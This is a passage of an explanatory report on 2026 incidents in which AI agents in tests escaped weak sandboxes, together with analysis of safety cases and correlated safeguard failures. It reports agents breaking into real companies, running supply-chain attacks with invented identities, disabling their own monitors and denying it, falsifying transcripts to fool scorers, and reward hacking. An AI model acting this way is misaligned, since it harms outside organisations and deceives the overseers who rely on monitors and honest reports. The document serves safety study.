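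| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package service, and an OpenAI team notices forbidden internet access at around the same time |
| 26 June | Agents gain administrator control of the service |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and responders trace it to an ExploitGym test, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–5 July | The service fails under the agents' traffic, and a second alert leads staff to the administrator-level break-in |
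| 5–6 July | OpenAI rebuilds the service, removes the shared login and blocks the known flaws |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the service again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces a security incident |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems leads staff to stop the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the Hugging Face breach |

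The monitoring tool worked on 27 June, two weeks before the breach. Responders understood that agents were using the package service to communicate and to reach other parts of the network. The failure was in the decision that followed. OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for incident response did not recognise the significance of the communication between agents in early July, and that some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

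The repair of 5–6 July closed the routes that staff knew about. In the Swiss cheese model, this amounts to plugging holes in one layer of defence without adding another. The repair had some effect, as three attempts to reach outside addresses failed on 6 July. But agents succeeded within about a day of the tests resuming, and over the following days they exploited more flaws that nobody had known about. Patching is a reasonable response to an accident with a known cause, but a weak one when thousands of agents will keep searching the same software for flaws.

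Once inside Hugging Face, the agents went from running commands on one machine to having administrator-level access across several groups of servers in under 13 hours. They ran code on 41 of the company's production machines and downloaded four private code repositories.

OpenAI discovered the link partly by luck. The alert on 19 July concerned a separate attack on OpenAI's own infrastructure, which had played no part in the breach. While investigating it, staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after its own incident. Without the second attack and Hugging Face's own investigation, OpenAI might have taken much longer than nine days to find the link.

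The response on 19 July was faster than in June, but it still took about five and a half hours to stop the tests after the alert. In that time agents read 956 stored passwords and keys, including credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. OpenAI also found that agents from a different model had regained administrator access using material the earlier agents had left. The clean-up of 5–6 July could not have removed that material, because the material included a key that agents stole on 13 July.

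### Unsolved tasks and shared discoveries

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved in OpenAI's internal tests, despite many attempts. These 198 were 22% of the set but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as a solved one.

ExploitGym had said that some of its tasks might be impossible. OpenAI believes that difficult tasks led agents to probe their surroundings. The 93% figure strongly supports this, but it doesn't separate the effect of difficulty from the effect of time spent working. OpenAI also found that agents were more likely to join the discussion the longer they worked, and an agent with an unsolvable task has reason to keep working.

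Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, investigated the agents' behaviour in the incident (*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Over 90% of the agents active in the discussion during the attack joined in quickly, although they acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was outside the task and unethical.

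Those 1,200 were a small share of the tens of thousands of agents OpenAI had launched. With so many agents, even an unlikely escape can become likely. If each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out (an invented figure), at least one of 20,000 agents would find it about 86% of the time. Because the agents could communicate, one discovery was enough for all of them.

The two accounts differ on what the agents were looking for. OpenAI says they were trying to find or steal solutions to the tasks. Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly looking for information on how the automatic scorer worked, because many had concluded that their tasks were impossible and were trying to get a passing mark anyway. If that is right, keeping the solutions out of reach would not have removed the reason for the attack.

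Wijk and two colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and saw more than a thousand transcripts, the records of what agents did and how they reasoned. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their findings, but they say that, apart from exceptions they note, it removed nothing important to their conclusions. They did not examine OpenAI's response to the alerts, so OpenAI is the only source for the account of the June decision.

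The transcripts were also imperfect evidence. According to Wijk and colleagues, agents trying to fool the scorer had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts the researchers evaluated. OpenAI says that no attempt it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors use. The two statements may refer to different records. Either way, an investigator needs a log that the agent cannot write to, just as an airline pilot cannot edit the flight recorder.

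### Anthropic's review of past tests

OpenAI's announcement on 21 July led Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. In six of those runs, Claude broke into the systems of three outside organisations.

All six were "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which the agent has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but the environment, which belonged to a testing firm called Irregular, had a live connection. Anthropic blames a misunderstanding between the two companies.

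In four runs, the fictional target company had the same name as a real website. The AI model Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company instead, and obtained passwords and access to a database with several hundred rows. It continued after recognising that the system was real.

In another run, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, the public site where most Python software comes from. The package stayed online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems, one of which belonged to a security company. Claude used stolen credentials to get further into that company's systems. In the last of the six runs, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded the target was real.

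The network barrier around these agents was misconfigured before they started, so none of them had to break out of a sandbox. Anthropic lists checks that could have caught the mistake, including testing every internet connection in advance, watching the logs live and reading them more thoroughly afterwards. Trying to contact one outside website before each run would probably have exposed it. Live monitoring would also have had plenty of time to catch it, since each run involved between 10 and 34 hours of activity.

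The instructions said that Claude had no internet access. This was meant to describe the barrier, but it was false and made the failure worse. It misled both the model and the testers, much as a control room light misled the operators at Three Mile Island. Anthropic thinks Claude might have behaved differently if the instructions had said the internet was real.

Six runs out of 141,006 is about one in 23,500, but this rate doesn't measure the chance that an agent with an open connection will attack somebody, because many of the runs may have had no working connection, or a task that the agent could finish without looking further. The count was also incomplete. Anthropic reports in a second assessment that its July search, which relied on an AI agent, missed a set of transcripts from environments with internet access. These contained a fourth incident, in which an early version of Claude Opus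 4.6 attacked outside systems in January.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan flagged 9.2 million (about 2%) for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents, involving seven runs, and no others as serious. That is reassuring about Anthropic's past tests, though a search that uses Claude to judge Claude's behaviour may share some of Claude's blind spots.

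The second assessment also revised the explanation. In July, Anthropic had called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model, because Claude had repeatedly written that it was in a simulation. Anthropic now says it should not have drawn such strong conclusions from what Claude said it believed. It found that the models tended to dismiss evidence that the internet was real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The configuration mistake is still enough to explain how the agents got out, since Anthropic believes none of this would have happened in an isolated environment, but it does not explain what they did once they were out.

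### One testing firm, three developers

Irregular also tested models for other developers. Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026) reports that models from Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI all reached the internet and compromised outside organisations during Irregular's tests. The OpenAI case was separate from the Hugging Face breach. According to OpenAI's account, quoted by the software developer Willison (2026), a fictional target again shared its name with a real website, which the model exploited because the test environment was mistakenly connected to the internet.

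Three developers with different models, staff and safety procedures suffered much the same failure because they used the same outside tester, and a mistake in its test environments exposed all three. This was a common-cause failure across companies, even though each developer could have regarded the tester as an independent check.

Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* says that a few interactions with its environments unintentionally had internet access. CyberScoop's *Irregular says ‘human oversight’ responsible for AI sandbox escape incidents* reports that the firm normally checks that a fictional company's name does not belong to a real one, and that it attributed the missed match to "human oversight", meaning a mistake by its staff. Both mistakes were needed for an agent to attack a real company with the same name as the fictional one, because the agent could not have reached that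 company without internet access. Even with internet access, a unique name would have prevented some of the attacks, but not the one through PyPI.

Irregular told Semafor that this was not a "sandbox escape". That is correct in the narrow sense that the models did not break an intact barrier, but the distinction made no difference to the companies they broke into.

The firm also argues that some tests need controlled internet access, because real attackers use the internet and a model tested without it would seem less capable than it is. This is a fair point, but it does not excuse these cases, where the firm had meant to block internet access.

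### Open internet access at AISI

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, deliberately gave agents internet access during a cybersecurity challenge so that they could download tools. It also switched off the developers' filters against cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* describes 122 runs of the challenge with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations.

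In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. It invented several identities and used them to press a maintainer to approve the change, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no resulting harm, but says that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that this depended on people being vigilant.

Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. The runs were not independent, so these counts may overstate the difference between the models. One agent left public messages and accounts that later agents found and reused, and most of the 19 actions came from a single sustained line of activity. The other five models took no unsanctioned actions in a total of 44 runs, which, by the rule of three, only rules out a combined rate above about 7%.

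The agents ran in virtual machines, and none tried to break out of them or attack AISI's own systems. This sandbox protected AISI, but no equivalent barrier protected anyone else. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, AISI's technical report names five possible contributing factors and acknowledges that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. AISI says it had judged the risk of open access acceptable for earlier models and did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as models improved, so its design basis, in nuclear terms, was out of date.

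The unsanctioned actions began on 25 July. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test itself, so up to three days passed before anyone noticed. On the morning of 28 July, its general security monitoring flagged unusual data transfers, and staff stopped all the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. This was the best response to an alert in any of these cases. A month earlier, OpenAI had decided to let a test continue after an alert.

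### Cases from October and November

Later cases show that agents can get around barriers outside cybersecurity tests and without a faulty sandbox. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) describes two internal coding jobs at OpenAI. On 3 October an agent told not to send messages on the workplace chat app switched off alerts meant for the security team. Three days later another agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer that it had not.

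OpenAI does not know whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tend to evade monitoring. Either way, the design was weak because it let the agents change the system monitoring them. On 18 November OpenAI disclosed another case, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. An agent had written scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them.

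The case involving Google's models is less certain. AndreyEx's *Gemini AI-агенты обходили защиту и атаковали реальный сайт*, a Russian article relaying a report by the news site BleepingComputer, describes an experiment by the company Trajectory Labs. The company gave agents a deliberately impossible task, to obtain the official answers to mathematics problems that did not exist, and told them never to give up. On 20 October about 40 agents began probing the live website of Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the mathematics test. Over three hours they sent 36,411 requests to a test address. When the researchers moved the experiment to a local copy of the site, some agents got back to the live one. Trajectory Labs says the agents used Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but Epoch AI could not confirm this.

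American agencies have since named such events "control incidents" in voluntary guidance dated 16 October, according to Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*.

### Comparing the failed barriers

| Case | Isolation from the internet | What failed | What the barriers or victims had in common | Time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Present, but flawed | The package service, then the decision to continue after an alert | One service for thousands of agents | 23 days from the first alert to the link with Hugging Face |
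| Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI models at Irregular | Absent by mistake | Network configuration and checks before the test | One testing firm | About seven months for Anthropic's January incident |
| AISI | Absent on purpose | Limits on what agents could do online | Public accounts that later agents reused | Up to three days |
| Trajectory Labs and Epoch AI | Absent | Limits on what agents could do online | One impossible task for about 40 agents | Epoch AI noticed the activity itself |
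| OpenAI coding jobs | Not a sealed test | Monitoring | Agents could change their own monitors | At most 17 days |

Only the first case in the table is clearly an escape through a flaw in a barrier. The agents had to find weaknesses unknown to the software's makers, so a more carefully configured sandbox of the same design might still have failed. The Irregular cases did not require this skill. Anthropic says its models used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords, so a much less capable agent might have done similar damage. These cases are good evidence that organisations do not reliably provide good isolation, but not that AI models can defeat it.

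OpenAI calls its incident an outlier that arose from a rare combination of impossible tasks, persistent models and messages between agents. The other cases suggest that impossible tasks and persistent models are common. In two of the incidents at Irregular, Claude looked on the internet after it failed to reach its simulated target. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt indicated that the task had no permitted solution, though agents also misbehaved in runs where a permitted solution existed. Trajectory Labs deliberately set an impossible task. In the risk formula, an unsolvable task acts as an initiating event, and a developer that runs very large numbers of tests should expect to set some unsolvable tasks by accident.

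Incidents took longest to discover when nothing broke. OpenAI's agents overloaded a service and set off alarms, but traffic through a connection left open by mistake can look like ordinary work. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by the end of July had not noticed the intrusions either. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* points out that a company's legal duty to report an incident begins only when it knows about it. Such a duty would have started in August for the January attack.

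## Can an AI model itself be made reliable enough?

The sandboxes of 2026 would have mattered much less if the agents inside them had kept to their tasks. Developers also try to make the model itself robust, so that it stays within what its user intended even when a task is impossible, a tool is broken or somebody tries to trick it. This is similar to using thicker steel at the chlorine works, except that engineers understand steel far better than anyone understands an AI model.

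### Specifications, conditions and tests

An engineer can check whether an aircraft pump meets its specification, such as a flow rate at a given pressure. Nobody has written an equivalent specification for "do what the user intended". Developers train models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task and the training software strengthens whatever behaviour scores well. The score is a proxy for what the user intended and can miss part of it.

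When OpenAI reviewed how it had trained the models behind the Hugging Face incident, it found a case where training had rewarded an agent for breaking the rules of its task. The agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that let it reach the original, copied the answer and received a good score, which made similar behaviour more likely in future. Penalising every shortcut would not solve this, because users often want unexpected shortcuts. OpenAI says this makes it difficult to separate acceptable shortcuts from unacceptable ones during training.

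A wing also has a design basis, which lists the gusts and loads it must withstand. A general-purpose model has no such list, because its users can ask it for almost anything, and even its developer does not fully control the conditions in training. In May 2026 OpenAI gave an agent a spreadsheet task that needed online files, but the environment had no internet access. Nobody had meant the task to be impossible. The agent spent a long time looking for a workaround and tried to break into the package service.

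In another training task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but the site had no way to set one. The agent discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to take control of the machine and changed the time stamp. It got a good score for this too. OpenAI found that such probing became more common during one of the training runs that produced the model that drove the Hugging Face attack.

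The third difference is that a wing bends the same way on a test rig as in flight, whereas a model can detect signs that it is being tested and respond to them. Researchers call this evaluation awareness, and AISI warns that it can make test results unreliable. The problem may be getting worse. In a safety document quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported more signs of it in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September 2026.

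### What clean test runs can show

If a developer runs a model 10,000 times on realistic tasks and sees no serious misbehaviour, the failure rate is probably below 3 in 10,000, by the rule of three. If customers then run the model a million times a day, it could still fail up to 300 times a day.

| Test runs without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible at a million runs a day |
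|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 | 300 a day |
| 300,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10 a day |
| 3 million | 1 in a million | 1 a day |
| 3 billion | 1 in a billion | 1 in about three years |

A large developer could carry out three million runs, and its customers would add another three million in three days. AI developers could therefore collect enough data much sooner than aircraft makers, who would need centuries to collect enough flying hours. But a failure in a customer's run does real harm, and it counts in the statistics only if somebody notices it.

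The calculation also assumes that the tests are a fair sample of real use. Suppose one real task in 1,000 is impossible, and the model attacks an outside system in one impossible task out of 100. At a million runs a day, that makes ten attacks daily. If the developer has removed every impossible task from the test set, no number of test runs will reveal the problem.

### AISI's simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra

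Published misbehaviour rates are far above the levels at which this limit would matter. In July 2026 AISI reported that every model it tested had attempted to cheat in its cybersecurity evaluations by taking a forbidden or out-of-scope action to reach the goal. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%, according to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026). The models often did not disclose the cheating when questioned afterwards.

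In September AISI published a test, run before GPT-6 Astra's public release, in which the model's misconduct was more elaborate. According to Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the agent worked in a simulation without internet access, and AISI gave it a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task. In some runs Astra then tried a supply-chain attack, which reaches a target by tampering with software that the target uses. It wrote malicious code for third-party software and submitted harmless contributions first to win trust. It also posted supportive comments under other invented identities until the simulation's reviewer approved the code.

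Astra carried such an attack through to the end in 29.2% of runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and the older GPT-5.5 never did (Help Net Security, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to*, 2026). AISI had switched off the model's cyber classifiers, the filters that normally block this kind of activity, so the figures show how the model behaves without these filters, not how the product that customers use behaves.

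Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which neither older model ever did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes took this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. A supervisor who answered "no" might have stopped some of the attacks. Even when AISI reworded the instructions to restrict the agent explicitly to a list of local systems, Astra still occasionally carried out a complete attack.

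AISI regards evaluation awareness as the main limitation of these results. It could bias them in either direction, since a model that detects a simulation might behave better because someone may be watching, or worse because nothing in the simulation is real.

### OpenAI's own measurements

OpenAI used what it had learned from the Hugging Face incident to build a different test. It gave models difficult or impossible tasks and counted how often they went beyond the permitted targets. Without production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in 0%, according to OpenAI's launch announcement.

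| Measurement | Who ran it | Safeguards | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Going beyond permitted targets on hard or impossible tasks | OpenAI | Production safeguards absent | Sol 48%, Astra 0% |
| Supply-chain attacks in a simulation | AISI | Cyber classifiers off | Sol 6.3%, Astra 29.2% |
| Compromising infrastructure outside the task | OpenAI | Production setup and system prompt, compared with lighter prompts | Less than 1% of the baseline rate |

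The two tests rank Sol and Astra in opposite orders. The most likely explanation is that the tests measure different behaviour, and that OpenAI had tested for the kind of failure it already knew about. A score of 0% is encouraging for that kind of failure but only weak evidence that a model avoids others. AISI draws a similar lesson from its own work, which relied on information from past incidents, and calls finding failures that earlier models did not show "an urgent and open technical question".

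The last row of the table comes from OpenAI's technical report on the Hugging Face incident. During the incident, the agents had neither OpenAI's production system prompts (standing instructions that a developer places ahead of the user's request) nor its other deployed safeguards. OpenAI later measured how often a model tried to compromise infrastructure outside its task in the same set of cybersecurity exercises. In preliminary experiments, the rate fell about a hundredfold with the production system prompt and harness (the software that connects the model to its tools) of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Elsewhere in the report, OpenAI attributes the same reduction to the ChatGPT setup. In both places it says the rate "can" fall this far, so the figure may be a best case.

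This is a large effect for a measure that takes little effort, and it suggests that some of the agents' misconduct came from a lack of clear limits. It also means that tests without production safeguards can greatly overstate the risk from the finished product. But the risk that remains after a hundredfold reduction depends on the starting rate. If the starting rate were 10% of runs (an invented figure), 0.1% would remain, or 1,000 attempts a day at a million runs a day. The reduction also depends on the model following its instructions, which Astra did not always do in AISI's simulation.

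### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Internal tests can lead a developer to hold back a model. In late September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the planned successor to GPT-6 Astra. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, gave the Wall Street Journal two reasons, quoted in thezvi's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*. The model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and had not done. It also went ahead without asking permission, and sometimes tried to use outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe.

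OpenAI ran these tests itself, so outsiders have to take the result largely on trust. Still, a company has little reason to exaggerate the faults of a flagship product it shelves. The case also shows how poorly evidence about one version carries over to the next. OpenAI had called GPT-6 Astra its best-aligned model, meaning the one that kept most closely to people's intentions, but the next version was less aligned.

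OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of its reports. thezvi argues that similar scores mean OpenAI is losing ground, because he expects tests to become more misleading as models improve. That is a judgement, but models' growing awareness of being tested supports it.

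### Probabilistic risk assessment

Other industries also have to approve systems that nobody can test for long enough. Nuclear engineers turned to probabilistic risk assessment, which calculates the chance of an accident from the failure rates of smaller parts. The model for this work was the Reactor Safety Study, which a team under Norman Rasmussen completed for the NRC in 1975.

The study combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts from an initiating event, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each barrier according to whether it works. A fault tree works backwards from the failure of one barrier to its possible causes. At the chlorine works, the valve might fail to shut because it sticks (probability 0.005), because it has no power (0.003), or because both gas detectors miss the leak. If the detectors fail independently with probabilities of 0.04 and 0.05, both miss it with probability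 0.002. Adding the three causes gives approximately

**0.005 + 0.003 + (0.04 × 0.05) = 0.01**

which is the failure probability that goes into the event tree.

Rasmussen's team estimated that a reactor core would melt about once in 20,000 reactor-years. Reviewers for the NRC supported the method in 1978 but concluded that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty, and in January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the study's executive summary. The accident at Three Mile Island happened two months later. The study had drawn attention to small leaks and operator error when regulators were concentrating on large pipe breaks. Its method had therefore been more useful for finding weak points than for reliably estimating the total risk, and regulators used it more widely after the accident.

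An AI model is hard to break down in this way because it consists of billions of numbers that training has adjusted together, and no group of them has a failure rate an engineer can look up. The method works better for the whole system around the model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that an agent tries to leave its task in one run out of 1,000, that a monitor misses one attempt in 20, and that the sandbox fails one time in 100. The agent would escape in about one run in two million, or once every two days at a million runs a day. This estimate holds only if the tests used to measure these rates resemble real use and the barriers fail independently.

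### Safety cases after Piper Alpha

A safety case combines such calculations with other evidence. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The owner of the chlorine works might claim that gas will reach the houses less than once in a million years, and argue that the valves stop most leaks and the sealed room holds the rest. The evidence would include test records for the valves, a pressure test of the room and a study of what could disable both. An inspector can then challenge any link between the evidence and the claim.

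The Piper Alpha disaster made safety cases much more prominent, although British nuclear and chemical plants had already used similar documents. On 6 July 1988, workers on this North Sea oil platform started a pump without knowing that colleagues had removed its safety valve for maintenance. Gas escaped and exploded, and 167 people died. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended in 1990 that every offshore operator submit a safety case to a regulator for acceptance, and Britain made this law in 1992. Operators then had to show that their own platform was safe, whereas earlier rules had mostly required them to follow detailed instructions.

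A safety case can also give false comfort. In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Its manufacturer, BAE Systems, had drawn up a safety case for the aircraft a few years earlier. The Nimrod Review, published by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave in 2009, found that competent work on the safety case would have revealed the danger of leaking fuel near a hot pipe. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and about 30% unclassified. Because Nimrods had flown for more than 30 years, the people involved assumed that the aircraft was safe and treated the case as paperwork to confirm it.

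Haddon-Cave wanted to keep safety cases, but he wanted them to be short, easy to understand and written largely by the people who use the equipment. His criticism applies to any organisation that decides to go ahead and writes the safety case afterwards.

### OpenAI's proposal for training runs

Researchers began adapting the idea to AI before the 2026 incidents. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most advanced models should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy. That August, AISI announced plans to sketch safety cases for models more advanced than any that existed then.

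OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that "structured safety documentation should be required" before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. This is a lower standard than a full safety case, which OpenAI calls an "aspirational north star". The company doubts that a case for an AI model can yet be as rigorous as one in aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings complexity that nobody has seen before.

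OpenAI had already acted on a similar principle in August. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that the company kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while smaller runs provided more evidence of alignment.

The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the proposed contents. Developers should:

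- check training tasks for flaws that reward cheating, using both AI agents and people
- measure evaluation awareness and set levels at which a run may not continue
- keep automated graders from seeing the model's written reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to disguise it
- attack their own sandboxes with versions of the model in training
- store records of agents' activity where nobody can alter them
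- monitor runs live and pause them automatically if necessary.

According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, would review the safety case, and each could veto the run. Their handling of safety cases and incidents would count in their performance reviews. This addresses the weakness at Maersk, where managers had no such incentive to fix the network.

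The most important difference from the offshore system is that an oil company has to convince an outside regulator, while these managers all work for the company that wants the run to continue. Giving several managers a veto makes a careless approval less likely, but they see the same evidence and face the same competitors. The guidelines also cover only reinforcement learning, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company. thezvi doubts that they would be enough but thinks that following them fully would put the industry far ahead of where it was.

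### What a training safety case could rest on

The simplest safety argument is that a model lacks the ability to do serious harm. AISI published a template for such "inability" arguments in November 2024, using offensive cyber capabilities as the example. OpenAI can no longer make this argument for its strongest models, since it rates GPT-6.2 Astra at "Critical", the top level of its scale for cyber capability.

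A developer could instead use test results to argue that the model behaves well. The conflicting results for Astra show how much that conclusion depends on the choice of test. A reviewer would want tests that the training team had not designed or trained against, and would want to know the number of runs and the safeguards in use.

Monitoring a model's reasoning could support this argument. Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a monitor can search it for signs of a plan to cheat. In AISI's sabotage tests, reading the reasoning revealed things that the finished work would have hidden. In 65% of the cases in which Claude Mythos Preview continued sabotage already under way, its reasoning did not match what it presented, compared with 5–8% for two earlier Claude models. But this evidence depends on what the model writes down. OpenAI found that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than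 GPT-6 Astra at evading this kind of monitoring in some tests, and has called for auditing methods that go beyond reading the reasoning.

By December 2026, OpenAI wanted every developer to demonstrate adequate safeguards whenever a model was about to pass an agreed level of capability. For the first such level, it proposed criteria based mainly on whether people can still monitor the model, but it did not settle who would enforce them. It suggested setting the levels mainly by how well a model predicts text, which its chief scientist acknowledges is hard to compare between companies.

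OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, says that the company cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm during research. It therefore relies heavily on sandboxes and other security measures at that stage, and trains its frontier models without live internet access. It relies more on alignment after release, when the model needs wider access to be useful.

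## Would several safeguards on an AI system fail together?

If nobody can show that a model is reliable enough by itself, its developer can add other safeguards and hope that at least one works. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) argues that AI safety will need this kind of defence in depth, because no single brilliant idea will solve the problem. The extra safeguards help less if one cause often defeats several of them.

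Dung and Mai (2025) point out in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* that ten safeguards would be no better than one if they always failed in the same situations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both appeal to defence in depth, but Dung and Mai knew of no earlier work devoted to whether AI safety techniques fail in the same situations.

### Seven techniques and seven ways to fail

Dung and Mai, whose analysis appeared in conference proceedings in July 2026, compare seven techniques for aligning AI systems with people's intentions:

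- **Human feedback:** people rate a model's answers, and training strengthens the kind they rate highly.
- **AI feedback:** another model does the rating, using rules that people wrote.
- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, which may end up better than its teacher.
- **Debate:** two AI systems argue opposite sides before a human judge, and training rewards the winner.
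- **Representation engineering:** researchers find patterns of activity inside a model that match concepts such as honesty, then strengthen or weaken them.
- **Scientist AI:** a proposed system explains observations and answers questions but does not pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into easier ones for weaker AI systems, and developers train a stronger system on the combined work.

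They then ask whether each technique might fail under seven conditions. The technique may cost so much that developers avoid it. AI systems may become extremely capable, or improve in sudden jumps. A model may learn early in training to pretend to be aligned. Several AI systems may collude against the people overseeing them. Bad behaviour may spread from a narrow task to unrelated ones, as happened when researchers trained models to write insecure code. Judging an answer may be no easier than producing it. A model that behaves well in training may behave differently elsewhere.

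| Technique | Cost | Capability | Pretence | Collusion | Spread | Judging | Behaviour elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | – | Fails | Fails | – | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| AI feedback | – | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Weak-to-strong training | – | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Debate | Unclear | Fails | – | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
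| Representation engineering | – | – | Fails | – | – | – | Fails |
| Scientist AI | Fails | Unclear | – | Unclear | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification | Fails | – | – | – | – | – | Fails |

"Fails" here means only that a technique has a non-negligible chance of failing under a given condition. The three techniques that are easiest for developers to adopt (human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training) share five weaknesses. All three adjust a model that has already learned from huge amounts of text, and all need a supervisor who can recognise a good answer. Adding AI feedback to human feedback therefore does little to help when neither a person nor the rating model can assess an answer.

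Debate and representation engineering share far fewer weaknesses. A model that learned early to deceive might fool researchers who study its internal activity, but an opponent in a debate has a reason to expose the deception. Representation engineering does not need a judge who can follow a superhuman argument, as debate does. The only weakness they definitely share is that good behaviour in training may not carry over to deployment.

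Dung and Mai recommend research on combining these two techniques. They also recommend studying how training carries over to new situations, because problems with this affect six of the seven techniques. They suggest that publicly funded projects could develop Scientist AI, because private companies would fear falling behind if they used it. They also want governments to be able to influence the pace of AI development. More generally, they argue that researchers should often prefer a technique with unusual weaknesses to a more reliable one that fails in the same situations as existing techniques.

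Dung and Mai made these judgements by reasoning from how each technique works and from published experiments. They did not measure how often any two techniques fail together. Two techniques that are both vulnerable to pretence might fail on the same model every time or almost never, so nobody can calculate a beta factor from the table. Some entries are also doubtful. For example, the table lists iterated amplification as not vulnerable to pretence or collusion, but Dung and Mai write in the accompanying text that it may be prone to both.

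The analysis is also narrower than its conclusion about AI risk, because it covers ways of training and designing models and leaves out monitoring, testing and governance. Dung and Mai call these "importantly different" and therefore promising as additional layers. The overlap among training techniques is a good reason not to rely on several of them as separate layers, but it is weak evidence about whether a training technique and a network rule would fail together.

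### How often different models make the same mistakes

Researchers have measured one kind of overlap directly, by giving many language models the same questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, used answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. They compared every pair of models on the questions that both got wrong:

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random guessing |
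|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Models with the same developer, a similar size or the same underlying design agreed more often on wrong answers. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points and sharing a design by about 8. On Helm, sharing a developer raised it by only about 2 points, and accuracy mattered much more. Kim and colleagues estimate that when two Helm models from different developers are both wrong, and both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, they would give the same wrong answer about 74% of the time.

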